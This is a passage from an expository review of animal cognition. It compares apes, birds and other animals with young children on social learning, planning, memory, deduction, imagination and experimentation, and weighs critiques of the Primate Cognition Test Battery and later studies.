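*Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that Krasheninnikova and colleagues gave the battery to 37 parrots of four species. The birds often performed at chance, although the same species had done well in earlier studies, but their social scores were similar to those of chimpanzees. An animal that is mostly guessing can apparently match a chimpanzee on the social half of the battery, so chimpanzees' social scores may be weak evidence of what they understand.

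### A human experimenter and a human upbringing

The most obvious complaint is that people designed and ran the tests. The primatologist Frans de Waal told the Los Angeles Times in 2007 that the toddlers, unlike the apes, had been tested by members of their own species. De Waal, Boesch and colleagues followed up with a letter to *Science*, *Comparing social skills of children and apes* (2008).

Herrmann and colleagues anticipated this complaint and reply that, in earlier studies with the same social tasks, apes showed no sign of doing worse with a human partner than with another ape. They also measured how readily each participant approached new people and objects. The children were shyer than the apes, and an ape's boldness did not predict its social score.

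The second point is not very reassuring, since an ape can be at ease with a person and still find human gestures hard to read. In some species, gaze following clearly depends on whether the partner is human. Young ravens begin to follow the gaze of other ravens at about eight weeks, and the gaze of people seven weeks after that. Ring-tailed lemurs follow each other's gaze but did not reliably follow the experimenter's. Herrmann and colleagues themselves mention that dogs, which people have bred to live with them, do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones. Some of these tasks probably measure partly how ready an animal is to take help from a person, so the dogs' results are poor evidence that they are closer to having human culture.

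In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) list the 2007 study among nine comparisons in which apes and children differed in species and also in surroundings, relevant experience, recruitment, procedure and age. Any of these could have produced the gap. They compare this research with the intelligence tests of a century ago, when psychologists gave the same questions to recent immigrants and long-term residents of the United States and assumed the difference in scores was inborn.

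Small differences in how a test is set up can make infants and apes appear to differ in ability. Researchers reported that about half of a group of one-year-olds pointed to an out-of-reach toy from where they were, while apes always approached out-of-reach food before gesturing. But the toys were less than two metres away, while the food was six metres away. When Leavens and colleagues placed food at distances similar to those used with the infants, about half of 166 chimpanzees signalled from where they were.

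Their objection that apes sit in cages and children do not has less force against the 2007 study, where the children, like some of the apes, made their choices through holes in a plexiglass window. The objection about experience is much stronger, because a German toddler has spent two years with adults who point at things, hand things over and show how things work. In an earlier study of pointing, the apes did worse than children on average, but the two raised by people in a human setting did about as well as the children. Leavens and colleagues also cite Jamie Russell and others, who gave tasks like those in the battery to apes raised in close communication with people. Those apes did better than apes with an ordinary captive upbringing, particularly at communication, and their scores resembled the toddlers'.

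There are very few such apes, so their exact scores deserve little weight. If the result holds, a good part of the gap in communication comes from upbringing. But that wouldn't show that upbringing explains the gap in copying, or that a twenty-year-old ape with toddler-like scores will go on to learn what a toddler learns by age six.

Many sanctuary apes are also orphans, and *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* warns against taking the behaviour of traumatised or deprived apes as the upper limit for their species. *Psychological Health of Orphan Bonobos and Chimpanzees in African Sanctuaries* compared 14 orphans with 14 mother-raised apes and found no difference on social tasks, though the mother-raised apes did better on physical tasks. So losing a mother does not explain the low social scores, and if it affected the 2007 results, it probably lowered the chimpanzees' scores on physical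 tasks. This only partly answers Leavens and colleagues, because an ape mother does not teach her infant to follow human pointing.

### One age and few trials

The children in the 2007 study were all two and a half, while the apes were between 3 and 21. *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber, Herrmann, Tomasello and others, 2014) compared 48 children with 49 chimpanzees and bonobos in the same age range, from about two to four. Many of its 14 tasks came from the battery.

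Two-year-old children did better than the apes on social tasks and equally well on physical ones. By three they did better on both, and by four their lead on physical tasks was large. The apes' scores hardly changed between ages two and four. Children and apes did equally well on three tasks that measured attention and motivation, such as reaching into a dark box, so the children were probably not just trying harder.

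Age therefore does not account for the social lead. But the tie in physical skills, the more surprising half of the 2007 result, applies to toddlers and not to humans in general. The cultural hypothesis, that children use their social skills to acquire the rest, predicts that the social lead appears before the physical one. This order alone doesn't show that the social skills caused the physical ones to improve.

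Wobber and her colleagues also followed 44 young apes for three years. On average, the apes reached the pass mark for using a tool and for understanding a person's goal at about age seven. At eight, they had still not reached it for copying a demonstrated action. So apes develop some of the same skills years later than children, and copying is again the skill they do not seem to acquire without special rearing.

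The small number of trials matters less than the use of one kind of problem to represent a whole ability. With over a hundred children and a hundred chimpanzees, even a single trial each gives group percentages accurate to within about eight points, and the groups differed by 51 points in using the stick. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart, 2020) reports that chimpanzees who took 13 of the tasks again two years later performed much as before overall. A single kind of problem can mislead, however. Chimpanzees may have practised something like raking in food with a stick, and toddlers' failure at it hardly shows that humans are poor with tools.

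Small changes to a task can also alter the result. Schubiger and colleagues list several that help apes, such as placing the cups further apart. Chimpanzees are better at using an experimenter's cues to find hidden food when the experimenter seems to be competing for the food rather than helping. A battery of competitive tasks would probably have shown a smaller social gap.

### Could greater capacity produce an uneven advantage?

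Cantlon and Piantadosi reject the prediction that Herrmann and colleagues attributed to the general view. They argue that social learning puts especially heavy demands on general processing, because someone who learns by watching has to take in each step as it happens, while someone who learns alone can set their own pace and repeat steps. A species with less general processing capacity would then do worse at learning from others than at learning alone, even without a special social weakness.

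Suppose children can handle four pieces of information at once and chimpanzees three. Both will solve problems that require three or fewer, but only children will solve those that require four. If most of the physical tasks happen to require three and most of the social tasks four, this single difference in capacity will look like a social specialisation.

This is a fair criticism of the 2007 argument, because we should expect equal leads in every domain only if the tasks were equally demanding. But the scores do not fit the capacity explanation well either. Chimpanzees did better than children at following a reward while cups swapped places and at adding a hidden amount to another, and both tasks clearly require memory. Children did better at another tracking task, in which the reward moved out of sight inside a small cup. The results are therefore mixed, but they offer little evidence that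 toddlers have a larger working memory than adult chimpanzees.

These results are hard to explain on Cantlon and Piantadosi's account. If toddlers have more capacity than chimpanzees, they should not do worse at following the cups. If they don't yet have more, something else must explain why they copy so much better, perhaps motivation or two years of practice with helpful adults. Poor self-control doesn't easily explain the toddlers' losses either. They were better than the apes at holding back a wrong choice, and participants who were good at this also tended to do well on the physical tasks.

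Cantlon and Piantadosi could reply that capacity includes learning speed, and that speed matters more for copying than for watching cups. To test this, researchers would have to compare how fast each species learns the same solution alone and from a demonstrator. Cantlon and Piantadosi say such comparisons are rare.

Results from macaques are another problem for an explanation based only on capacity. Fichtel and colleagues describe a study in which four closely related macaque species took the battery. The species did about equally well on physical tasks, but the more tolerant ones did better on one social task and at self-control. This is roughly the comparison MacLean recommended. It suggests that temperament can alter a social score without altering physical ones, though a single social task is weak evidence.

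### Eighteen years of ape data

Most studies of apes involve a few animals and a single kind of task, so it has been hard to tell whether an odd result comes from the individual ape, the task or the species. In April 2026, *EVApeCognition* (Sánchez-Amaro, Ebel van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) released 262 datasets from 150 papers published between 2004 and 2021, all on experiments at the research centre in Leipzig Zoo. Of the 81 apes covered, all but three took part in more than one study, and the average ape took part in almost 40.

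Researchers can now check whether the same apes do worse on social problems than on physical ones across dozens of procedures instead of 16. They can follow individuals for years and see whether social scores rise as an ape gets used to human experimenters, as the objection about experience implies. They could also rate each task by how much an ape must hold in mind, and test whether success falls equally in both domains as that load increases. If social tasks remained harder for apes at the same load, that would be evidence against the capacity explanation.

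Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues removed all results from human participants from their dataset, so measuring the human advantage requires matching the ape data with children's scores from the original papers. They recovered data for only 61% of the eligible papers, and for a smaller share of the older ones. The apes, mostly from one zoo, have also had far more practice at tests than almost any others. They therefore represent wild apes poorly, but they are useful for finding out how much of the gap with children remains when apes, too, have had years of experience with people.

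## Planning, memory, deduction, explanation, imagination and experimentation in other animals

The Primate Cognition Test Battery has tasks on memory for places and on simple causes, but none on planning, imagination or experimentation. Researchers have designed separate tests for these abilities, as well as for deduction and explanation, and animals have passed a surprising number of them. As with the battery, an animal may pass a test without having the ability being tested, so it matters how well an animal with a simpler mind would do on the same test.

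### Planning

Planning is doing something now because it will be useful later. Jays store food, but they might do so from an inborn habit, without expecting to be hungry. A convincing test of planning therefore uses a task for which the species has no inborn habit.

In *Apes save tools for future use*, Mulcahy and Call (2006) trained five bonobos and five orangutans to use a tool to get a treat from an apparatus, according to Scientific American. They then blocked the apparatus, let each ape choose among suitable and unsuitable tools, and sent it out of the room. An hour later, the ape could return and use whatever it had brought back. Both species chose suitable tools, took them away and brought them back more often than chance would predict, including when the wait was 14 hours.

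In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) gave hand-raised ravens two tasks that wild ravens don't face, opening an apparatus with a stone and trading a token with a person for food. Four birds took part in each. They had to pick the stone or token from a tray that also held three useless objects, and every bird chose correctly on its first trial. After a 15-minute wait, they used the stone successfully in 79% of trials. They picked the token 143 times out of 144 and traded 78% of the tokens they had picked. After a 17-hour wait, they succeeded in 89% of trials with the stone and 96% with the token. When the tray also held a small treat, they passed it up in about 73% of trials, and always did so when there was no wait.

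Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, showed that an animal might do all this without thinking about the future. His model animal has two kinds of memory. One, *v*, is the value of taking a certain action on seeing a certain thing. The other, *w*, is the value of the thing itself. When the animal sees something, acts and then meets something else, both values move part of the way towards the value of what came next:

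change in *v* = α(*u* + *w*′ − *v*)

change in *w* = α(*u* + *w*′ − *w*)

Here *u* is the inborn value of what came next (high for food, zero for a stone), *w*′ is the value it has gained through learning, and α is the speed of learning.

In Lind's simulations, α is 0.2 and the good food is worth 6. The first time a raven gets food from the apparatus, the apparatus's value rises from 0 to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The next time the raven takes the stone to the apparatus, the stone's value rises to 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 because it led to the apparatus. With enough repetition, the stone's value approaches 6. The small treat is worth only 2, so the raven comes to prefer that sort of stone to the treat and keeps it, even if it can't use it until the next day.

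The simulations reproduced the main patterns in both studies, including the ravens' higher scores. The ravens had more training than the apes, with 35 practice trades of the token, and had already learned that the other objects were useless. A version of the model without *w* failed because it could not learn to value anything that didn't lead to food immediately. The fit is loose, since the model underestimated the ravens' success with the stone and Lind had to assume the birds' starting preferences. But he claims only that nobody can rule out associative learning, and his simulations support that.

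Mulcahy and Call had tried to rule out the possibility that the apes brought the tool because they liked it rather than because they were planning. In their last experiment, apes received a treat for coming back with the tool but did not use the tool to get it. If they simply liked the tool, they should have kept bringing it, but two of the four never did and the other two seldom did, according to Science News' *Mental Leap*. Lind replies that the tool was less obviously connected with the food in this version, so it is unclear what either explanation predicts. Critics also point out that apes in such studies did nothing to keep their tools safe and often lost them, according to *An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use*, whose title describes an exception. Even a study with positive results, *Great apes can defer exchange*, concedes that its apes may have picked an object because of the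 rewards it had brought before.

Young children seem to make choices of this kind. In a 2018 experiment, children saw a problem and then chose between two objects that had both brought rewards, only one of which would solve it. Those under five chose at random, although they remembered which problem they had seen. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, therefore gave crows a test in which every tool had been useful before. The team included both believers in animal planning and sceptics. The crows had learned to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a platform and a hook with a food dispenser. The test had three stages:

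1. The crow saw one apparatus with food in it for a minute and then moved to the next compartment.
2. Five minutes later it chose one object from a stick, a stone, a hook, a ball and a piece of apple.
3. Ten minutes after that, it could go back to the apparatus with whatever it had chosen.

The crows practised this routine only with the tube, which made the stick the most rewarding object. In the test, they saw the platform or the dispenser instead. Three of the four crows chose the right tool in 9, 7 and 7 trials out of 10, and the fourth did so in 3, where guessing would give 2.

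A general liking for useful objects cannot explain this. But a crow might have remembered the platform and picked the stone because it associated the two, without expecting to see the platform again. To test this, Boeckle and colleagues suggest destroying the apparatus in front of the bird before it chooses. A crow that was thinking ahead should then take the apple.

Another experiment never rewarded the right choice. Eight scrub-jays learned that they would get breakfast in one room but not in another. On a single evening, they could then store food in both. *Time in mind* reports that they put about 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other. However, these birds specialize in hiding food, and they may simply store it where they have been hungry. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* reports that Canada jays did not show the same foresight.

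Some crows therefore prepare for a particular task that is out of sight, which is planning in a modest sense, though this doesn't show whether they picture the future. Human plans still reach further ahead and are more novel. In these experiments the animal makes one choice and waits at most a night. Wild chimpanzees seem to build their night nests in the direction of the next morning's feeding tree, according to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues, 2020), and they use several kinds of tool in sequence to take honey from a hive. But people plan years ahead for things they have never done, such as crossing an ocean.

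### Memory

A chimpanzee named Ayumu is famous for beating people at a memory test. Inoue and Matsuzawa taught the numerals 1 to 9 to three young chimpanzees and their mothers (*Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, 2007). Ayumu, who began at age four, did best. In the hardest test, five numerals appeared on a touchscreen for 210 milliseconds, too short a time to look around the screen, and then turned into white squares. Ayumu had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. He got about 79% of trials right, and did no better when he had three times as long to look. Nine university students got about 40% right at the shortest duration, according to Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown*, and did better when they had longer. Ayumu's mother, Ai, did worse than the average student.

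The comparison between Ayumu and the students was unfair because Ayumu had far more practice. He had spent a long time on similar tasks and then took ten sessions of 50 trials, while each student took one session. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (2009), Silberberg and Kearns let two people practise, and both became as accurate as Ayumu. In 2010 Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported that two students who had practised did substantially better than he had. Matsuzawa has also reported chimpanzees that were right 80% of the time with eight numerals, and these human results, which are for five numerals, don't show whether people could match that.

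It is also unclear what the task measures. Inoue and Matsuzawa compared Ayumu's skill with *eidetic imagery*, the ability to retain a detailed picture of a scene, which is more common in children than in adults. Such a skill might be separate from the working memory that people use to solve problems. According to Collins in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, Read, Manrique and Walker put chimpanzee working memory at only about two items and question whether Ayumu's task tests it. A later study, *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, found that chimpanzees made more errors on longer lists even when the numerals stayed visible. Some of their errors on hard lists therefore come from difficulty with the numerals rather than from forgetting.

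Ayumu does at least show that a chimpanzee can take in a brief display about as well as a person with practice. VOA reports Matsuzawa's suggestion that people don't need this skill because they have language. That is possible, but there is no human weakness to explain if people do equally well with practice.

Apes seem much worse than people at remembering arbitrary order. In the experiment by Lind and colleagues, which bonobos found very hard, five people learned to tell two sequences apart after about 22 trials. Antoun, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Can monkeys and apes use sequence order to resolve perceptual ambiguity?*, trained two macaques and a bonobo named Kanzi to touch a rounded shape, then a squared one, then a pointed one. Kanzi needed 4,570 trials over 137 sessions, and the macaques needed 6,433 and 4,791. When a shape is halfway between rounded and squared, people tend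 to call it rounded if it has just taken the rounded shape's place in the sequence, but neither Kanzi nor the macaques showed this tendency.

The animals in this experiment were also slow to learn a simpler task that involved no order. Before learning the sequence, they had to learn to match each shape with another of the same type. That took Kanzi 5,935 trials and the macaques 28,685 and 34,448, which was longer than the sequence took. These animals therefore seem to learn arbitrary rules on a screen very slowly, whatever the rules are about.

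*Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* makes the related objection that most studies compared animals with adults who had spent years counting, reading and listening to music. In its experiments, both people and chimpanzees told sequences apart more easily when the events made causal sense. A chimpanzee may therefore remember the steps of cracking a nut much better than a sequence of coloured lights.

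People also remember particular events in their own lives, which psychologists call *episodic memory*. Patients who lose it through amnesia also lose the ability to think about their own future, so it matters for planning. Some animals remember what happened, where and when, but researchers can't ask them whether they relive it. *Episodic memory in animals?* points out that an animal could learn throughout its life without remembering any single event. On measures that researchers can compare directly, the memory gap between people and other animals ranges from none, when recalling five numerals after a glance, to a hundredfold or more in the number of trials needed to learn a sequence.

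### Deduction

The simplest deduction that researchers test in animals is reasoning by exclusion (A or B, not A, therefore B). In the usual test, the experimenter hides food in one of two cups and then shows that one is empty. Apes, monkeys, dogs, several birds and children as young as 23 months choose the other cup.

This success doesn't show that they deduced anything. An animal that avoids a cup it knows is empty will end up at the right cup because no other is left. Alternatively, Brian Leahy and Susan Carey suggest that apes and very young children guess where the food is, treat the guess as a fact and replace it if it proves wrong, without thinking in terms of possibilities.

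A test with four cups separates these explanations. The experimenter hides one piece of food in the first pair of cups, A and B, and another in the second pair, C and D. She then shows that A is empty. B now certainly has food, while C and D each have a 50% chance. These are the chances that each kind of animal will choose the right cup:

| Strategy | Two cups | Four cups |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the empty cup and choose at random from the rest | 100% | 33% |
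| Guess where each piece is, and correct a wrong guess | 100% | 50% |
| Deduce where the food must be | 100% | 100% |

The middle figure is 50% because the guesser ends up believing that two cups hold a reward, B and whichever of C or D it guessed, and sees no reason to prefer either.

In *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task*, Jones and Call (2025) tested sanctuary chimpanzees with two pairs of cups, each pair hiding one piece of food. When the experimenter revealed that one cup was empty, the chimpanzees chose its partner, which had to contain food, in 48% of trials. Three-year-old children do reliably better than chance on this version. The chimpanzees did well, however, when the experimenter removed a cup that had food in it, leaving its partner empty. They then chose from the other pair in 85% of trials, where random choice would give 67%. Children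 do not do this reliably until they are five. What the chimpanzees saw in one cup evidently changed what they expected of its partner. Jones and Call concluded that chimpanzees judge which cup is more likely to have food without treating any cup as certain.

Jones and Call tested 19 apes of four species at Twycross Zoo in England. In one version, the experimenter uncovered the first cup. In the other, the ape chose the first cup and then chose again from the remaining three. When the experimenter uncovered the cup, the apes moved to the other pair in 69% of trials after a cup with food, when they should have moved, and in 60% after an empty cup, when they should have stayed. This small difference in the right direction came from the bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. The chimpanzees' choices did not depend reliably on what they had seen.

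One five-year-old orangutan did far better. When she made the first choice herself, she moved to the other pair in 90% of trials after finding food but in only 8% after finding nothing. She did this from the first session, so she had probably not learned it from the rewards. But she was much less consistent when the experimenter uncovered the first cup. Across all the apes, scores on the two versions did not correlate.

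The orangutan might have been following a rule such as "move after a success, stay after a failure". To check, Jones and Call retested the nine best apes, along with six chimpanzees in Edinburgh, and mixed in trials in which both pieces of food went into the same pair of cups. In these trials, an ape should stay after a success and move after a failure. The apes responded differently to the two kinds of trial, so they were not all following one fixed rule. But on the ordinary trials they no longer did reliably better than chance, and the orangutan made some of the errors that the rule would produce.

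The apes may fail because of lapses in attention or memory. When both pieces of food went into one pair of cups, the experimenter screened off only that pair and never touched the other, yet the apes made about a fifth of their first choices from the untouched pair. An ape that makes this mistake has lost track of the food before it needs to deduce anything. Jones and Call conclude that the four-cup test depends too much on other abilities to be a good test of logic in apes.

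In a two-cup test, chimpanzees chose one of two cups without seeing inside it. The experimenter then showed them what was in the other cup and threw it away. The chimpanzees could keep their cup or swap it for a piece of food half the size of the hidden piece. They swapped more often when the other cup had held the food. They could not have succeeded by avoiding a cup they had seen was empty, because they never saw inside their own. This is the best evidence that chimpanzees can infer that one cup is empty from seeing the food in the other, but they would make the same choices if they were weighing probabilities.

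The idea that something *must* be true may separate people from apes here. It matters in a long argument because the chance that every step is correct shrinks with each uncertain step. Ten independent steps that are each 90% likely to be correct are all correct only about 35% of the time. No test has yet shown whether apes lack this idea or just lose track of the cups.

### Explanation

An animal can use cause and effect well without asking why something happened. In 2001 Daniel Povinelli and Sarah Dunphy-Lelii looked for signs of this curiosity in seven chimpanzees and in children aged three to five. They taught both groups to stand blocks upright, and sometimes gave them a faulty block that would not stand. About 61% of the children looked at or felt the bottom of the faulty block, but none of the chimpanzees did.

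The chimpanzees may have failed simply because they did not care about the block, whereas the children had probably played with blocks for years among adults who ask and answer questions. Seven animals is also a very small sample. Still, the result fits Penn and colleagues' theory that only humans reason about hidden causes. Taylor (2020) reviews similar evidence about New Caledonian crows. These crows make some of the most sophisticated tools of any animal, yet a growing number of studies have found no sign that they reason about causal mechanisms they cannot see.

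A 2025 study by Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues, *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, suggests that chimpanzees understand something about why evidence is good or bad. Each chimpanzee chose a box after a clue that it held food, then got a clue pointing to another box and could switch. The chimpanzees were more likely to switch when the second clue was stronger, as when they saw food after only hearing something rattle. They also responded less to a clue that only repeated what they already knew, and they changed their minds when they found out that a clue had been misleading, for example because a stone had made the noise. A habit of trusting their eyes over their ears could explain why they switched for stronger clues, but it would not as easily explain the other two results.

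Discounting the rattle is easier for an animal that understands that the noise has a cause, which could be the stone instead of the food. However, the sight of a stone could simply have made the box less attractive. The experimenters also supplied the alternative cause, whereas the children with the faulty block looked for one. Chimpanzees may be able to use an explanation when they meet one but seldom search for one. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the block experiment with a failure that chimpanzees care about, such as a familiar tool that stops producing food.

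### Imagination

To imagine something is to represent it while knowing that it isn't there. Young children show this most clearly in pretend play, as when they pour pretend tea from an empty pot and don't try to drink it. Observers have described Kanzi, a bonobo who learned to communicate with a keyboard of symbols, appearing to eat food that didn't exist. These reports are hard to interpret because he might have been copying movements that amused people.

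In a study published in 2026, Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye tested whether the bonobo Kanzi could keep track of imaginary objects. An experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty cups, then pretended to tip one of them out. When she asked Kanzi where the juice was, he pointed to the other cup about two thirds of the time, compared with the half expected from guessing. He might have thought that there was real juice he couldn't see, so a second experiment let him choose between a cup of real juice and a cup of pretend juice. He usually chose the real juice. A third experiment, with imaginary grapes, had much the same result as the first.

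Kanzi could have succeeded in the pouring game by avoiding the cup that the experimenter had just pretended to empty. That rule works for real juice, and he may have applied it to the experimenter's movements without imagining any juice. If so, his success would resemble that of an animal that avoids the empty cup in the exclusion test. He had also spent his life among people and symbols, so other bonobos might do worse. The study is good evidence that an ape can follow a simple game of pretence, but not that apes invent such games.

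Imagination also lets people consider two futures at once. Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf tested this by dropping a reward into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, so that it fell out of one of two openings at the bottom. Four-year-olds immediately held a hand under each opening. Apes and two-year-olds covered only one, which is what they would do if, as Leahy and Carey describe, they made a single guess and treated it as fact. Hope, Dittakul and colleagues (2025) report in *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* that later studies of apes and other primates have had mixed results.

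Hope and colleagues gave the same problem to 12 elephants, which could cover both openings by curling their trunks. One of them, Nammei, covered both in 89 of the 299 trials she did alone, and no other elephant did so in more than 8. Covering both openings always catches the food, so an animal that does it once by accident may do it again. Only success on the first few trials is therefore good evidence of imagination. An animal that fails may still understand that the food could come out of either side, but not think catching it more often is worth the effort.

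Monkeys may have a limited ability to imagine themselves in a future situation. In *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition* (2026), macaques showed some ability to predict how well they would do in a decision they had not yet faced, though less than people. This falls far short of building Suddendorf's nested scenarios.

### Experimentation

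An experiment changes one thing, keeps the rest the same and compares the results. Someone who shakes, bites and drops a rattle may learn a lot, but they are exploring it rather than experimenting with it. Most of the evidence on animals is about exploration, which is much easier to observe.

Laumer, Kansal and colleagues (2025), in *Wild and zoo-housed orangutans differ in how they explore objects*, recorded about 12,000 cases of exploration by 51 Sumatran orangutans of all ages. Those in zoos explored more often and were more likely to explore several objects together. They performed 123 different exploratory actions, 13 of them with tools, while wild orangutans performed 63, 3 of them with tools. Zoo orangutans used more varied actions even on natural objects that wild orangutans also have, so having more toys doesn't fully explain the difference. Zoo orangutans don't have to travel to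 find food, and they spend more time on the ground with both hands free.

A typical bout of exploration lasted about 30 seconds in both places, and actions seen in both first appeared at similar ages. Wild orangutans explored most at two or three years old, and human infants' exploration also peaks at around two. The study shows that orangutans can explore in many more ways than they normally do in the forest, so a species' everyday behaviour may understate its ability.

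Laumer and colleagues defined exploration as prolonged, non-repetitive and usually destructive handling of objects, so their study doesn't show that the animals experiment. Repeating an action with one small change would be closer to an experiment, but the definition excludes that sort of repetition.

Preschool children can test possible causes one at a time when there is something to learn from doing so. In a 2011 study by Claire Cook, Noah Goodman and Laura Schulz, children learned either that all beads made a toy light up or that only some did. They then received two beads joined together. Children who knew that some beads didn't work often pulled the pair apart and tried each bead separately, while the others rarely did.

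The closest comparison with an animal is a 2014 experiment by Alex Taylor and colleagues. Two-year-old children and New Caledonian crows saw that an event produced a reward, then had the chance to cause the event themselves with an action they had never tried. Only the children did so. The crows' failure is more striking because the task required only one useful action, which is less than a controlled experiment requires. The result may not apply to apes, however, and nobody seems to have given them a task like the one with the beads.

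Seven- to ten-year-old children often change several things at once when they design a test, but David Klahr and Zhe Chen found in 1999 that they improve when taught to change only one at a time. Part of the human advantage in experimentation therefore comes from instruction, although children begin to isolate causes before they start school.

### How large the gaps are

In this table, a gap is one of *degree* if some animals clearly do part of what people do, and one of *kind* if no animal has shown any of it. It is *undecided* if the evidence conflicts or if a simpler explanation still accounts for the animals' successes about as well as the ability itself would.

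| Ability | Best result in animals | What is still missing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Three of four crows chose the right tool for a task they would face 10 minutes later | Long plans with many new steps | Degree |
| Memory | Ayumu recalled five numerals after a fifth of a second | Quick learning of arbitrary orders | Degree |
| Deduction | Chimpanzees doubted their own cup after seeing food in the other | Treating a conclusion as certain | Undecided |
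| Explanation | Chimpanzees changed their minds when a clue proved misleading | Searching for the cause of a surprise | Undecided |
| Imagination | Kanzi kept track of pretend juice in about two thirds of trials | Inventing and combining imagined situations | Undecided |
| Experimentation | Zoo orangutans explored objects with 123 different actions | Changing one thing at a time to learn its effect | Kind, though researchers have hardly tested apes |

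## Learning, communication and cooperation in other animals

Learning from others, communicating and cooperating are social abilities, and culture depends on all three. The more humans exceed other animals in them, the stronger the support for the cultural view of human dominance, and the less of that dominance needs to be explained by planning and reasoning.

### Learning alone and learning from others

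Most animals learn much by trial and error, and many also learn from one another. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* describes bighorn sheep that people released where earlier herds had died out. The sheep did not migrate at first, but over decades their descendants migrated further and became better at reaching fresh grass higher up. Their knowledge seems to have improved over generations, though perhaps a single clever sheep could have found the same route. It is harder to show that animals can learn from others what they could not have discovered alone, as people do with most of their technology.

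Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, built the puzzle box that has come up several times already. It had three stages:

1. Slide a door to uncover a poor reward (carrot for the animals, a small sticker for children).
2. Press a button and slide the door further, for apple or a better sticker.
3. Turn a dial and slide the door further still, for grapes or the best sticker.

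| | Number tested | Hours with the box | Reached stage 2 only | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3–4 | 35 | 2.5 | 4 | 15 |
| Chimpanzees | 33 | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| Capuchin monkeys | About 20 | 53 | 2 | 0 |

One chimpanzee also reached the last stage, though summaries of the study often credit only children with doing so. The researchers trained one female in each of four other chimpanzee groups to solve the whole box, but this did not help the other members much.

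The children worked on the box together. They told each other what to do 23 times ("push that button there"), copied one another, and gave away stickers 215 times. The chimpanzees and capuchins never gave away food. All 15 children who reached the last stage had received instruction or a gift, or had mostly copied others, and none of the 11 children without any of this support got that far. Dean and colleagues concluded that cumulative culture requires teaching, imitation and generosity together.

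The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks that gifts helped children learn, because a child can receive a sticker only if someone else in the group has already won one. Children in successful groups would therefore receive more gifts even if gifts taught them nothing. The rewards also differed between species. Victoria Horner, a primatologist, asked in National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't* whether the children would have been so easy-going if they had been working for candy.

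The study also did not test what children could do alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues did so in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* (2020), and found that children can reach the last stage without social support. The box therefore shows cumulative culture only if the term means a process in which later steps build on earlier ones, rather than a product that no individual could make alone. *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* describes a building task designed to look for such a product, in which young children did not improve on one another's work beyond what a child could do alone.

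Human adults can sometimes improve on earlier work without being taught. In the basket experiment described in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, the amount of rice the baskets held increased as much when people could only examine earlier baskets as when they had a teacher, though teaching made the baskets sturdier.

### Two experiments from 2024

Claudio Tennie and others have argued that apes do not copy *know-how*, meaning how to carry out a technique. On this account, an ape that sees others at a termite mound may learn that the mound is worth visiting, but it works out for itself how to fish for termites. An ape tradition would then consist of many animals reinventing the same technique. Supporters point to captive chimpanzees that began cracking nuts without anyone to copy.

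To test this, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (*Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, 2024) put a kind of vending machine in each of two large enclosures at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open against a spring, put the ball in a hole in the drawer, and push the drawer back. None of the 66 chimpanzees managed it in three months, although about 75 balls lay around each machine. The chimpanzees were motivated, since each group once broke the lid off its machine and ate the peanuts.

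The researchers then trained one female from each group in eight short sessions. Over the next two months, 14 other chimpanzees learned the technique. Rachel saw it nine times before she first succeeded, and went on to do it 926 times. Renate saw it 406 times and never succeeded.

Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, gave bees a box that took two steps to open. A bee had to push a blue tab aside, for no reward, before it could push a red tab and reach sugar water. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day over 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. To train demonstrator bees, the researchers had to put a temporary reward under the blue tab. Yet 5 of 15 untrained bees learned to open the box by foraging alongside a demonstrator, without ever getting a reward for the first step.

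These results weaken the claim that only humans can learn from others what they could not invent, because one clear exception would refute it. But it is hard to prove that an animal *could not* have invented something. If each chimpanzee had a 1% chance of finding the solution in three months, there would be a 51% chance that none of the 66 did. At that rate, more than half of them would find it within 20 years, assuming they stayed interested. The machines stayed in the enclosures for another eight months without any sign of success, which makes a 1% chance less likely but doesn't rule it out. The bees are a better case, because the longest test lasted longer than a forager's working life. In one study, bumblebees foraged for an average of eight days before they died, and 22 days at most.

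It is less clear what the animals copied. All five successful bees had demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement, while none of the five bees whose demonstrators made two separate pushes succeeded. A bee that followed closely behind a squeezing demonstrator would make nearly the same movement and reach the sugar without needing to imitate anything.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues say that further work must establish whether their chimpanzees copied know-how or something simpler. The set-up also changed for the second phase, when the machine was at the edge of the enclosure and a person supplied the peanuts. Chimpanzees that had watched more successes did learn sooner, which suggests the demonstrations mattered. However, a chimpanzee that likes to sit near the machine will probably both watch more and try more.

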